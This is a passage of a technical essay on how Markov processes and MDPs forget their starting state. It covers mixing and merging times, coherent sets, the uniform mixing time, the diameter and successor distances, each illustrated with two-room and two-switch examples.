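Bolouki and Malhamé (2013), in *Consensus Algorithms and the Decomposition-Separation Theorem*, explain Sonin's physical picture of the result. Each state is a cup, and the probability of being in it is the volume of liquid it holds. At every step, some of the liquid in each cup flows into others according to the transition matrix. The theorem divides the cups into groups, whose members may change from step to step, so that only a finite total volume flows between groups. The volume in each group converges. If sugar is dissolved in the cups, its concentration also converges, to the same value in every cup of a group. The division is unique, except for groups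 whose volume vanishes and which exchange only a finite total volume with the rest.

Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga illustrate the theorem with seven states and two alternating matrices. Wherever it starts, the process ends up in one of two loops, moving either between states 2 and 1 or between the pair {4, 7} and the pair {5, 6}.

| Time | First loop | Second loop | Leftover states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 4, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
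| Odd | 1 | 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 7 |

The lasting variable here is which loop the process is in, and identifying the loop from the state requires knowing the time. At an even time, state 2 belongs to the first loop, while at an odd time it is a leftover state that the process eventually stops visiting. A search for fixed sets of states that the process never leaves would find {1, 2} but miss how that set is divided by time. The same thing happens in the two rooms if the occupant changes room with probability 1 − 1/(4t²). One cell is then the left-hand room at even times and the right-hand room at odd times, and the other cell is the reverse.

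The theorem describes what information about the start remains, whereas the Telephone Theorem shows only that the amount levels off. Once the final cell is known, the state eventually gives no further information about the start. The surviving information is therefore exactly what the final cell gives about the start, which is at most log₂ k bits. In the seven-state example, at most one bit survives, however the process starts.

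Grabchak and Sonin (2020), in *A Zero-One Law for Markov Chains*, prove a related result that also covers countably infinite state sets. If an event depends only on the distant future, such as the process finally following a particular cell, then late in a run its probability given the current state is almost certainly close to 0 or 1. An observer who knows the matrices can therefore infer the lasting variable from the current state and the time, without a record of the past. The starting point may not be recoverable this way. With p_t = 1/(4t²), the current room eventually predicts the final room almost perfectly, but it matches the starting room only 68% of the time.

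The theorem has three serious limits as a general theory of slow variables. One is that it covers only finite state sets, which excludes learners with continuous parameters or memories that grow without bound. Grabchak and Sonin's law extends part of the result to countable sets, but does not provide the finite list of cells.

It also gives no rates. If the occupant changes room with probability one in a billion at every step, then k = 1 and there is no lasting variable. If the occupant changes room with probability 1/2 at each step for a billion steps, and then the door locks, then k = 2 and the room is a lasting variable. But during the first thousand steps, the first occupant almost never leaves the starting room, while the second forgets it at every step. The cells describe the infinite future, so they are wrong about the first thousand steps in both cases.

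The cells depend on the whole sequence of matrices, which an agent's policies help determine. In the two-switch example, an agent that always chooses x has one cell with y on and another with y off, while an agent that always chooses y has one cell with x on and another with x off. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga mostly study a stronger property, merging for every sequence drawn from a given set of matrices.

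### Coherent sets over a finite time

Researchers who study the ocean and atmosphere face the problem of rates because they want to find structures that last for days or months in a flow that never repeats. In *Transport in time-dependent dynamical systems*, Froyland, Santitissadeekorn and Monahan (2010) look for coherent pairs. A coherent pair is a set of locations A at the start of a chosen time window and a set B at the end, such that nearly everything that starts in A finishes in B. The two sets must hold equal mass, but they need not overlap, since an eddy can drift across an ocean and still keep most of its water.

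This definition alone is too easy to satisfy in a flow without randomness, because any set is perfectly coherent with its image under the flow. In a chaotic flow, however, that image soon becomes thin, tangled filaments. Froyland and colleagues therefore require the pair to remain coherent under a small amount of diffusion, which quickly leaks mass out of filaments but hardly affects compact shapes.

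To find the pairs, they divide the region into small boxes and estimate the matrix P of probabilities of moving from each box to each other box over the whole window. Let p be the distribution over boxes at the start and q = pP the distribution at the end. They calculate the singular values of

D_p^{1/2} P D_q^{−1/2},

where D_p and D_q are diagonal matrices with p and q on the diagonal. The largest singular value is always 1. The second-largest, σ₂, comes with two vectors, one over the starting boxes and one over the final boxes. Dividing each vector at a threshold, so that high values fall on one side and low values on the other, gives the sets A and B.

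Singular vectors replace the eigenvectors that identify slow variables under a fixed matrix. An eigenvector describes a function that keeps its shape, so it can represent a structure that stays in place, such as a room, but not one that moves, such as a drifting eddy. Singular vectors come in pairs, so the function at the end can differ from the one at the start. If the matrix is fixed and reversible, and the process starts from its stationary distribution, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

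*An analytic framework for identifying finite-time coherent sets in time-dependent dynamical systems* (Froyland, 2012) extends the method from boxes to continuous space and proves a limit on coherence. If the starting region is split into two parts, and each is paired with a part of the final region that has matching mass, then the fractions of the two starting parts that end up in their partners add up to at most 1 + σ₂. Froyland assumes neither stationarity nor reversibility, and shows that diffusion alone brings singular values below 1 in these flows.

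The sticking door reaches this limit exactly. With p_t = 1/(4t) and a starting probability of 1/2 in each room, σ₂ is 0.71 over the window from step 100 to step 200. At the end of that window, each room still has 85% of its original occupants, for a total of 1.71. Over the window from step 100 to step 1,604, σ₂ falls to 0.25 and each room keeps 62%. Under the Decomposition-Separation Theorem, this process has no lasting variable because it eventually forgets everything, but the room is still a useful summary over the shorter window.

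Froyland and colleagues tested the method on a model of the stratosphere in which waves circulate on either side of a wandering jet. They divided the region into 28,200 boxes, released 400 simulated particles in each, and followed them for ten days. The method clearly separated the regions on the two sides of the jet, a division that was hard to see with a standard measure based on how fast nearby particles move apart. They also used it on European weather data to locate the Antarctic polar vortex, a mass of air that circles the pole and mixes little with its surroundings.

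The vortex shows why an abstraction in a changing environment can't be tied to fixed locations, which would no longer match the vortex once it moved. Whether a parcel of air is inside the vortex stays predictable for the length of the window, even though this isn't true of any fixed region of the map.

The analyst still chooses the window and the starting distribution p, and the method looks for sets that stay coherent throughout the window. *Detecting the birth and death of finite-time coherent sets* (2021) extends the method to sets that appear and disappear within a longer window. For an agent, both p and the matrix over the window depend on its policy, so coherent sets reflect how the agent moves as well as the environment itself.

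### What one run can reveal

Froyland and colleagues could release millions of particles into the same simulated flow, but an agent usually gets one run, and it matters a great deal whether the rules stay fixed during that run.

*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first method for calculating a confidence interval for a fixed chain's mixing time from a single run, with no prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. The chain must have finitely many states and be reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each transition as often as its reverse. The interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the run.

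The method estimates the relaxation time, 1/(1 − |λ|), where λ is the eigenvalue of second-largest magnitude. An expanded version, by Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), pairs the lower bound on the mixing time already applied to the two rooms with an upper bound:

t_mix ≤ t_relax ln(4/π_min),

where π_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state. For the rooms with a constant probability of 0.01, the relaxation time is 50 steps and the upper bound is 104.

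Eigenvalues close to 1 are hard to estimate from single steps, because a small absolute error in λ causes a large relative error in the relaxation time. Hsu and colleagues solve this by using every second observation, then every fourth, and so on, until the estimated gap between 1 and the eigenvalue exceeds 0.31. With accurate estimates in the two-room chain, the doubling stops at intervals of 32 steps, where the eigenvalue is 0.52, compared with 0.98 for single steps.

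The required run is still long. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for some chains with d states, no method can estimate the relaxation time to within a constant factor from fewer than about d·log(d)·t_relax steps. With a million states and a relaxation time of 1,000 steps, that is on the order of ten billion steps. A run that is short compared with 1/π_min may also never enter the rarest state, and so may provide no information about how hard that state is to leave.

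*Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) drops the requirement that the process be a Markov chain. The coefficient φ(m) is the most that knowing a past event can change the probability of a future event m steps later. Yao's estimate of the sum φ(1) + φ(2) + φ(3) + … converges to the true value as the run grows, or grows without limit if the sum is infinite. In the fixed two-room chain, φ(m) = 0.98^m/2, so the sum is 24.5. Because the result assumes nothing about how fast dependence fades, it cannot give the run length needed. It does require the process to be stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics do not change and that a single run eventually displays all of them.

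Without some such assumption, even an endless run is not enough to determine the merging time, because each matrix in a changing sequence acts only once and the run supplies only one observation of it. Suppose we have any record of which room the occupant was in at each step. The occupant might have had a probability of 1/2 of changing rooms every time, in which case each step erased the past completely. Or the probability might have been 1 at the steps where the occupant moved and 0 at the others, in which case no step erased anything. Both explanations are consistent with the record, and the second would have produced it with certainty.

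Learning anything requires assuming that neighbouring steps resemble each other. Truquet (2016), in *Local stationarity and time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, studies runs of n steps in which the matrix at step k is Q(k/n), so the run moves along a fixed path of matrices from Q(0) to Q(1). Truquet assumes that the path is smooth, meaning that the next-state distributions under Q(u) and Q(v) differ by at most L|u − v|^κ, for some constant L and an exponent κ between 0 and 1. He also assumes that forgetting is uniform, meaning that some fixed number of steps under any single one of the matrices brings every pair of starts closer by at least a fixed proportion.

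Under these assumptions, the process near any moment behaves almost like a stationary chain with the matrix of that moment. One can estimate that matrix by counting transitions in a window around the moment, giving less weight to those further away. A longer window reduces random error but includes more transitions from times when the matrix was different. When κ is close to 1 and the window length balances these two effects, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for a fixed chain. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a run about a thousand times as long, rather than the hundred times needed for a fixed chain.

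For example, suppose the probability of changing room rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.03 over 10,000 steps. A 1,000-step window in the middle contains about 20 room changes, enough to estimate the probability to within roughly 22%, while the true value drifts by only 10% across the window. If the same rise takes 1,000 steps, a window with the same drift is only 100 steps long and contains about two changes, so the estimate is almost useless.

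A "longer run" in Truquet's theory is therefore one in which the environment changes more slowly. Watching an environment for longer without slowing its changes does not improve the estimate of the matrix at a particular moment, because the additional data come from different matrices. The sticking door with p_t = 1/(4t) also violates the second assumption, since no fixed number of steps keeps reducing the difference between starts by the same proportion. The occupant moves so rarely that the record contains almost no evidence about the door's matrices, even though they change less and less, which should make them easier to estimate.

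Runs that do not merge raise a further problem, which smoothness does not solve. Each run eventually follows one sequence of cells, so it gives little or no evidence about the others. An occupant who is in the left-hand room when the door locks can learn how quickly the effect of position within that room fades, but cannot learn from experience that the effect of being in that room rather than another lasts.

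## Requiring every policy to forget

The mixing and merging times so far each describe one policy or one sequence of transition matrices. One way to get a number for the environment alone is to take the worst case. The uniform mixing time of an MDP is the largest mixing time of any stationary policy:

τ_unif = max over π of t_mix(π).

If the uniform mixing time τ_unif is finite, one can use it without knowing which stationary policy the agent follows, because after τ_unif steps the distribution of the state is within total variation distance 1/4 of that policy's stationary distribution. If even one policy fails to mix, the uniform mixing time is infinite.

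### Uniform mixing in learning theory

The quantity often appears in research on average-reward learning, which seeks a policy with a high long-run average reward. A learner has to compare many policies, and a short run gives little information about the long-run average of a policy that mixes slowly. Assuming a single bound on all the mixing times removes this difficulty.

Theorists who study how many samples a learner needs to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best usually assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a simulator supplies the next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions and a uniform mixing time of τ_unif, the learner needs about S·A·τ_unif/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (2021) constructs environments that need this many, with random restarts that make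 every policy mix. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a method that needs no more, but it requires an upper bound on τ_unif in advance. The paper's concluding remarks describe the estimate as conservative when only suboptimal policies mix slowly.

Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, call uniform mixing a "strong assumption" and replace it with a quantity that depends only on optimal behaviour. Let ρ be the long-run average reward of an optimal policy. The bias of a state s is the expected total by which rewards exceed ρ when the agent starts in s and follows that policy:

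h(s) = E[(R_0 − ρ) + (R_1 − ρ) + (R_2 − ρ) + … | start in s].

If the policy makes the process cycle, this sum may not converge, and one takes the long-run average of its partial sums instead. The span of the bias, H, is the largest value of h minus the smallest. It measures how much total reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best. Zurek and Chen prove that about S·A·H/ε² samples are enough if the agent can travel between any two states, except states that every policy eventually leaves for good. H is finite when there are finitely many states and actions, and it is at most eight times the uniform mixing time.

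The two quantities can differ greatly. In the two-switch example, the uniform mixing time is infinite because an agent that always chooses x never changes y. If the reward is 1 for each step that begins with x on, as before, the optimal policy earns 2 less reward on average when it starts with x off, so H = 2. If the agent instead earns 1 whenever it chooses x, the optimal policy earns 1 at every step from every state, so H = 0.

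In the second case, the span is zero even though the optimal policy preserves y forever, because the bias reflects only differences in reward and y doesn't affect reward. The span is therefore a better measure than the uniform mixing time of how hard it is to learn a good policy, but it doesn't measure forgetting, and it depends on the reward as well as the environment.

The span can also change abruptly. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) describes an environment with three states in which the best policy depends on whether a reward R is above or below 1/2. If one transition has probability 0.001, the span is 1/2 when R is just below 1/2 and about 500 when R is just above it. The paper proves that estimating the span to a given accuracy can take arbitrarily many samples, even with three states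 and two actions. Learning a good policy doesn't require such an estimate. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) achieves the same sample count without knowing the span, by trying several planning horizons and keeping the one with the best guaranteed performance.

Other recent work also assumes less about policies nobody intends to use. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) assumes only that at least one policy can get from any state to any other. For learning from stored data, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, give guarantees that depend only on the target policy, and warn that measures covering all policies can make a guarantee vacuous. These results make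 uniform mixing less important for learning, but they don't give another bound on how long the effects of the past can last under an arbitrary policy.

### When a common bound exists

If every policy mixes, including the deterministic ones, then a single bound on mixing time holds for all of them. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* proves this for finite environments in which every policy induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. If a policy is less than 1/4 from its stationary distribution after k steps, then so is every policy in some neighbourhood of it, because small changes in action probabilities change the chain only slightly. The set of all policies is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the largest of their values of k works for every policy.

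With the two switches, excluding the extreme policies "always x" and "always y" would still leave no common bound on the mixing time, because it grows without limit as a policy approaches either of them.

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, note that unichain environments, which have a single long-run regime under every policy, can also fail the uniform mixing condition. For example, if an occupant must change room at every step, there is one regime, but the process cycles for ever. The covering argument does extend to unichain environments if no policy produces a cycle.

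The covering argument gives no figure for the bound. An explicit figure is available if chance can override the agent. Suppose there is a probability α and a distribution ν over states such that

P(s′|s,a) ≥ α·ν(s′) for every s, a and s′.

At each step, the next state is then drawn from ν with probability α, regardless of the current state and action. Two copies of the process can share that draw, so each step multiplies the distance between their distributions by at most 1 − α. Every stationary policy therefore mixes within ln 4/ln(1/(1 − α)) steps, rounded up.

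With such resets in the two-switch example, fair coins set both switches with probability 0.01 at each step, and the agent's action then has no effect. The figures below for this example and its variants are illustrative calculations, not published results. If the agent always chooses x, y keeps its old value only until the first reset. The distance from stationarity after t steps is 0.99^t/2, which first falls to 1/4 after 69 steps.

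No deterministic policy in this environment takes more than 69 steps to forget its starting state, but a randomised policy that chooses y with probability 0.002 when y is off, and otherwise chooses x, takes 71. Its rare choices of y make "y off" less common over time, so a start with y off is further from the long-run distribution. Tuynman and colleagues distinguish the largest mixing time over deterministic policies from the largest over all stochastic policies, and here the two differ by two steps.

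*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reset probability to measure how long forgetting takes. If every m-step transition includes a shared draw with probability p, the forgetting time is m/p. The smallest possible value of this ratio is called the minorization time, which is 100 steps for the agent that always chooses x. The minorization time is equivalent to the mixing time up to constant factors, but makes it easier to see how much forgetting remains when the transition probabilities are altered.

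### Policies that change during the run

A uniform mixing time applies to each stationary policy separately, but not to switching among them, as the earlier example of alternating between actions A and B shows.

The resets cover policy switching because they don't depend on the action. Even if the policy changes at every step, each step multiplies the distance between any two starts by at most 0.99. The process therefore merges to a tolerance of 1/4 within 138 steps under any sequence of memoryless policies chosen without regard to the start. This bound is tight, because always choosing x takes exactly 138 steps.

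In online MDPs, rewards can change every round and the learner keeps revising its policy. Research on these problems assumes the same kind of one-step bound. *Relax but stay in control* (2013) requires a constant τ such that one step under any policy multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most e^(−1/τ). *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) states the condition in almost the same form and calls τ the mixing time, but this τ differs from the number of steps the distance takes to fall to 1/4. If 1% of steps are resets, τ is 99.5.

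The one-step condition implies that any two states share a possible next state under every policy. Policy A violates this, because state 1 leads only to state 2, and state 2 leads only to states 3 and 4. The condition can also be stricter than necessary, because trajectories from different starting states may need several steps to reach a common state.

*How to decide consensus?* (Blondel and Olshevsky, 2012) gives an exact test for whether every possible sequence drawn from a set of matrices forgets. It studies networks whose members repeatedly average their opinions, but the mathematics is the same. Forgetting fails for some sequence exactly when two groups of states can stay separate forever. More precisely, there must be a repeating sequence of l matrices and two lists of sets of states, S_1, …, S_l and S′_1, …, S′_l, where S_i and S′_i never overlap. Each matrix carries every state in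 one set into the next set on the same list, and the last set leads back to the first.

Actions A and B fail this test. Starting from state 1, A leads to state 2, and B then leads back to state 1. Starting from states 2, 3 and 4, A leads to states 1, 3 and 4, and B then leads back to 2, 3 and 4. Runs that start in state 1 are never in the same state at the same time as runs that start in the other three.

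If no such lists exist, every sequence forgets, and the same number of steps brings any two starts within a chosen tolerance under every sequence. A finite search can settle whether such lists exist, because for n states it only needs to check lists of at most 3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1 sets. That limit is 50 for four states but about 3.5 billion for 20. Blondel and Olshevsky prove that no method can always give the answer in polynomial time, even for two matrices, unless P = NP.

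### An agent with one bit of memory

All these bounds require the policies to be chosen without regard to how the run began. An agent that remembers a single bit about the start can get around them.

Resets still happen on 1% of steps. The agent notes at the beginning whether x is on. Whenever x differs from the note, the agent chooses x, which has a fair chance of restoring the original value. Whenever x matches the note, it chooses y, which leaves x alone.

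While x is right, only a reset can disturb it, and half of all resets happen to leave it right, so x goes wrong with probability 0.005 per step. While x is wrong, it becomes right with probability 1/2 at each step. In the long run, x is therefore wrong for a share

0.005/(0.005 + 0.5) ≈ 0.0099

of the time. It equals its first value about 99% of the time for ever. At any later moment the current value of x carries at least 0.92 of the original one bit of information about its starting value. The total variation distance between runs that began with x on and x off never falls below 0.98, although 138 steps would bring it down to 1/4 under any fixed sequence of memoryless policies.

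More frequent resets don't solve the problem. If half of all steps were resets, every fixed sequence would merge to 1/4 in two steps, but the remembering agent would still hold x at its first value two-thirds of the time.

The proof for memoryless policies relies on a shared reset putting two copies of the environment in the same state, after which they use the same policies and stay together. This fails here because the two remembering agents still hold different notes after the reset, so they act differently and their environments separate again. In effect, each start produces its own sequence of matrices. If the resets also replaced the note with a fresh coin toss, the 138-step bound would hold again for the enlarged state of switches and note.

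This agent is the earlier learner that looked at x once and then stopped learning, placed in an environment that keeps disturbing its work. Each value of its note selects an ordinary memoryless policy that either keeps x on or keeps x off, and both policies mix in two steps. Any agent that learns has some memory of this kind, so a bound over memoryless policies limits what the environment retains by itself, not what a learning agent can preserve in it.

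### Detecting a policy that never forgets

Checking whether an environment satisfies the condition can also be hard. A single policy is easy to check by drawing its possible transitions as a graph and seeing whether the process can end up in more than one regime, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

Tsitsiklis (2007) proves in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether some policy has several separate long-run regimes is NP-complete. A proposed policy is quick to check, but a polynomial-time method for deciding whether such a policy exists could be used to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, also in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

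The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into an MDP. The puzzle has variables x_1, …, x_n that can be true or false, and clauses such as "x_2 or x_4 or not x_5". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one term true in every clause. The MDP has two hubs, a and b, four states for each variable i (s_i, s′_i, t_i and f_i), and one state c_j for each clause j.

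| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| a | Any s_i or c_j, at random |
| b | Any s′_i, at random |
| s_i or s′_i | t_i or f_i, as the agent chooses |
| c_j | A state for one of the clause's three terms, as the agent chooses: t_k for "x_k", f_k for "not x_k" |
| t_i or f_i | a or b, as the agent chooses |

The process returns to a hub every three steps, so a policy has two regimes only if paths from a always return to a and paths from b always return to b. Both hubs lead to every variable. For each variable i, the policy must therefore send one of t_i and f_i to a and the other to b, and choose between them accordingly at s_i and s′_i. The policy thus assigns each x_i a truth value, which is true if t_i returns to a and false if f_i does.

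To test the assignment, hub a also leads to every clause state. From each clause state, the agent must pick a true term, because only a true term's state returns to a. It can do this at every clause only if the assignment solves the puzzle. Conversely, any solution gives a policy that keeps the hubs apart. Two regimes are therefore possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

A small change to the construction extends the conclusion to the uniform mixing time. As constructed, every policy cycles with a period that is a multiple of three steps, so none mixes. If the process instead stays in its current state with probability 1/2 at every step, the cycles disappear and the regimes stay the same. The uniform mixing time is then finite exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so deciding whether it is finite is at least as hard as deciding whether such puzzles have solutions.

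This describes the worst case. One can see at a glance that random resets guarantee a finite bound, and Tsitsiklis notes that a polynomial-time method is known for environments where each action has only one possible outcome.

Tsitsiklis contrasts the unichain condition with weak accessibility, the condition that Zurek and Chen's span result uses. Weak accessibility allows some states that every policy eventually leaves for good, but the agent must be able to get from any remaining state to any other. One can check this by drawing an arrow from one state to another whenever some action makes that move possible, then applying a standard graph algorithm. The check is easy because each journey can use its own policy. A policy with two regimes, by contrast, has to make compatible choices in all the relevant states at once, and the logic puzzle encodes that requirement. In the MDP built from the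 puzzle, every state is reachable from every other whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

The unichain condition is usually assumed to ensure that the best achievable average is the same from every start. Tsitsiklis argues that weak accessibility is a more natural condition for this purpose. It is also more general and easier to check. When it fails, the best average depends on the start for a range of possible costs. But weak accessibility does not guarantee forgetting, as uniform mixing does. The original two switches satisfy weak accessibility, and an agent there can still preserve y forever by leaving it alone.

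### How much lasting control the condition allows

Uniform mixing arguably holds only where agents have little lasting control, and so excludes the environments in which the distant future is most interesting. Under the resets, nothing an agent does and then leaves alone has much lasting effect. If two agents act differently once and then follow the same memoryless policies, the difference can change the probability of any event concerning the current state by at most 1/4 after 138 steps, and by less than 0.0001 after 1,000 steps. A door that can be locked permanently would violate uniform mixing, as would a notebook that nothing ever erases, if the notebook counts as part of the environment.

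The test environments in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* fit this description because chance or a built-in restart undoes what the agent has done. In a car-rental problem with 441 states, random rentals and returns make every transition possible, whatever the agent decides. In a small grid world, reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start.

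The objection is weaker for effects that an agent actively maintains. With resets at 1% of steps, one memoryless policy keeps x on 99% of the time and another keeps it off 99% of the time. Each agent controls x for as long as it follows its policy, much as heating keeps a house warm only while it runs. Uniform mixing rules out effects that last without upkeep, but it doesn't prevent an agent from controlling the long-run statistics of its environment.

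One can also create forgetting by restricting the agent, as Roger and colleagues do with their reference policy. In the two-switch example without resets, suppose the agent must give each switch a probability of at least 0.05 in every state. Any sequence of such policies, chosen without regard to the start, merges to 1/4 within 56 steps. The restriction also reduces the agent's control, so an agent that wants x on can keep it on only 95% of the time. An agent that remembers x's first value can still hold x at that value 95% of the time. The 56-step bound depends on both the environment and the restriction.

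Even a finite bound may be much longer than the times that matter in practice. If the resets in the two-switch example occurred once in a million steps, the environment would satisfy the condition with a merging bound of about 1.4 million steps, but an agent that chose evenly between the switches would forget almost everything within ten steps. The bound has to cover the longest-lasting feature of the environment that any memoryless policy could leave undisturbed, so environments that offer lasting control either violate the condition or satisfy it with a very large bound.

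## The shortest travel time over all policies

The uniform mixing time is infinite in the two-switch example because an agent can leave a switch alone forever. The shortest travel time instead measures how quickly an agent can get from one state to another using the best policy for that journey. In the two-room example, this measure distinguishes two explanations for the same mixing time of 35 steps. If the door opens freely but the occupant, out of habit, rarely changes rooms, the shortest travel time between the rooms is one step. If the door is so stiff that each attempt to pass through succeeds with probability 0.01, the shortest travel time is 100 steps on average.

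### The diameter

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, propose the diameter as a measure of an MDP's transition structure. Let T^π(s→s′) be the expected number of steps that policy π takes to reach s′ from s. The diameter is

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of T^π(s→s′).

Each pair of states can have its own fastest policy, and the definition doesn't depend on rewards. In the two-switch example, each coin toss gives the chosen switch the desired setting with probability 1/2, so each switch that differs takes 2 steps on average to set correctly. Both switches can differ, so the diameter is 4, although mixing times in the same environment range from 1 step to infinity.

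Auer and colleagues wanted to bound regret, the total reward a learner misses compared with an optimal policy. A learner that tries an inferior action may end up in a bad part of the environment and need about D steps to get back. With S states and A actions, they prove that UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most proportional to D·S·√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can guarantee better than √(DSAT) in every such environment. They consider the diameter D more natural than a mixing time for bounding regret. They note that it can also be much smaller, because it is easy to construct MDPs in which the ε-return mixing time is about D/ε.

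Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, compare the diameter with two quantities that require one deterministic policy to serve every pair of states. D_opt is the longest expected travel time under whichever optimal policy makes it shortest. D_worst is the longest expected travel time under any policy at all. It follows that

D ≤ D_opt ≤ D_worst.

The two switches show how far apart these can be.

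| Reward | D | D_opt | D_worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every state | 4 | 6 | infinite |
| 1 at each step that begins with x on | 4 | infinite | infinite |

In the first row every policy is optimal, but a deterministic policy can keep visiting all four states only by cycling through them. Each move takes 2 steps on average, and the state just behind the agent is three moves away, so reaching it takes 6 steps on average. In the second row, an optimal policy never turns x off once it is on, so half the states become unreachable. D_worst is infinite in both rows for the same reason as the uniform mixing time. Only D is unaffected by the reward.

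Bartlett and Tewari also relate the diameter D to the span H, the most that an agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is at most D. An agent in a poor state can travel to a better one and then behave optimally, so it loses at most the reward it would have earned on the way. In the earlier example, where the agent is rewarded when x is on, the span of 2 equals the expected time to turn x on.

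The bound can be very loose. In one of their examples, the agent earns slightly less than 1 per step in one state and exactly 1 in another, which it can reach but never leave. If the rewards differ by 0.01 and the move succeeds with probability 0.001, the span is 10 and reaching the better state takes 1,000 steps on average, but the diameter is infinite because the agent cannot return. They therefore define a one-way diameter, which counts only journeys to the best state.

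### The successor distance

An expected travel time is infinite if there is any chance of never arriving. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, avoid this by discounting. Choose a number γ between 0 and 1, and look at the state after a random number of steps K, where K = k with probability (1 − γ)γ^k. Let p^π(g|s) be the probability of finding an agent that started in s in state g at that time. The successor distance is

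d(s,g) = min over π of ln [ p^π(g|g) / p^π(g|s) ].

The ratio removes the effect of return visits. Once the agent first reaches g, its prospects are the same as if it had started there, so later visits contribute in the same way to both probabilities. If H is the number of steps until the first arrival, the formula reduces to

d(s,g) = −ln ( max over π of E[γ^H] ).

With γ = 0.9 and one switch to change, E[γ^H] = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82, so the distance is 0.20. With two switches to change, the waiting times are independent, so the expectation is squared and the distance doubles to 0.40. A journey that always takes n steps has a distance of about 0.105n, so these distances are equivalent to fixed travel times of about 1.9 and 3.8 steps. These are slightly below the expected times of 2 and 4 because discounting gives quick arrivals more weight than slow ones.

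The choice of γ can change which route counts as shorter. Suppose an agent can gamble on a shortcut, which reaches the goal in one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise never, or take a safe path of ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.80 for the gamble and 1.05 for the safe path. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.70 for the gamble and 0.10 for the safe path. The environment is the same in both cases, but the analyst's choice of a higher γ gives reliability more weight relative to speed.

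The successor distance satisfies the triangle inequality, d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g), even when transitions are random. The inequality holds because an agent can always head for the waypoint w and then follow the best policy for reaching g. Because the environment is Markov, the second part of the journey does not depend on how the first part went, so the expectation of γ raised to the total time is the product of the expectations for the two parts. Taking −ln turns this product into a sum. If the agent happens to reach g before w, the trip is only shorter. This policy needs to remember whether it has visited w, but for a single goal in a fixed MDP some memoryless policy does at least as well.

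Myers and colleagues present the triangle inequality as an advantage over earlier temporal distances, which they say violate it in random environments. However, the shortest expected travel time also satisfies it, by the same argument, though it cannot compare goals that the agent might never reach. Both quantities can differ by direction, since climbing a mountain is harder than sliding down it, so mathematicians call them quasimetrics.

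A learner can use the triangle inequality to plan routes it has never seen in full. Myers and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of recorded path through a two-dimensional space, then tested them on randomly chosen goals, some of which required joining pieces of different paths. Their agent reached about 80% of the goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.

### Distances under a single policy

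The formula also makes sense without the minimum over policies. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the successor distance under the agent's current policy to encourage exploration in environments that change from one episode to the next, such as newly generated mazes. At each step the agent receives a bonus equal to the smallest distance to its current state from any state it has visited in that episode. In the paper's hardest maze task, this agent came close to the best possible performance within 20 million steps, about half as many as the strongest alternative needed.

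For the two switches, the two versions of the distance differ sharply. The table gives distances for γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Only x differs | Only y differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for each goal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Chooses x with probability 0.98 | 0.22 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| Chooses x with probability 0.02 | 2.59 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Chooses x with probability 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
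| Always chooses x | 0.20 | infinite | infinite |

Like the eigenfunctions, the single-policy distances show which switch is slow under each policy. They also change as the agent learns. An agent that mostly chooses x would receive a large bonus, 2.59, the first time it changed y. If it then chose y more often, the distance would shrink. A distance used as a bonus only needs to describe what is currently novel to the agent, so its dependence on the policy does no obvious harm, but it does mean that the distance is not a property of the environment alone.

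### Recovering the shortest distance from any policy's data

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, propose a way to learn the minimised distance from recorded data, whichever policy produced them. Their method, Temporal Metric Distillation, begins with the successor distance under the data's own policy. It extends the distance to pairs (s,a), which represent an agent that is in state s and has committed itself to action a, and then imposes three constraints:

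- The triangle inequality must hold for all states and state–action pairs.
- The distance d(s,(s,a)) must be zero for every action, since committing to an action takes no time. Myers and colleagues call this action invariance.
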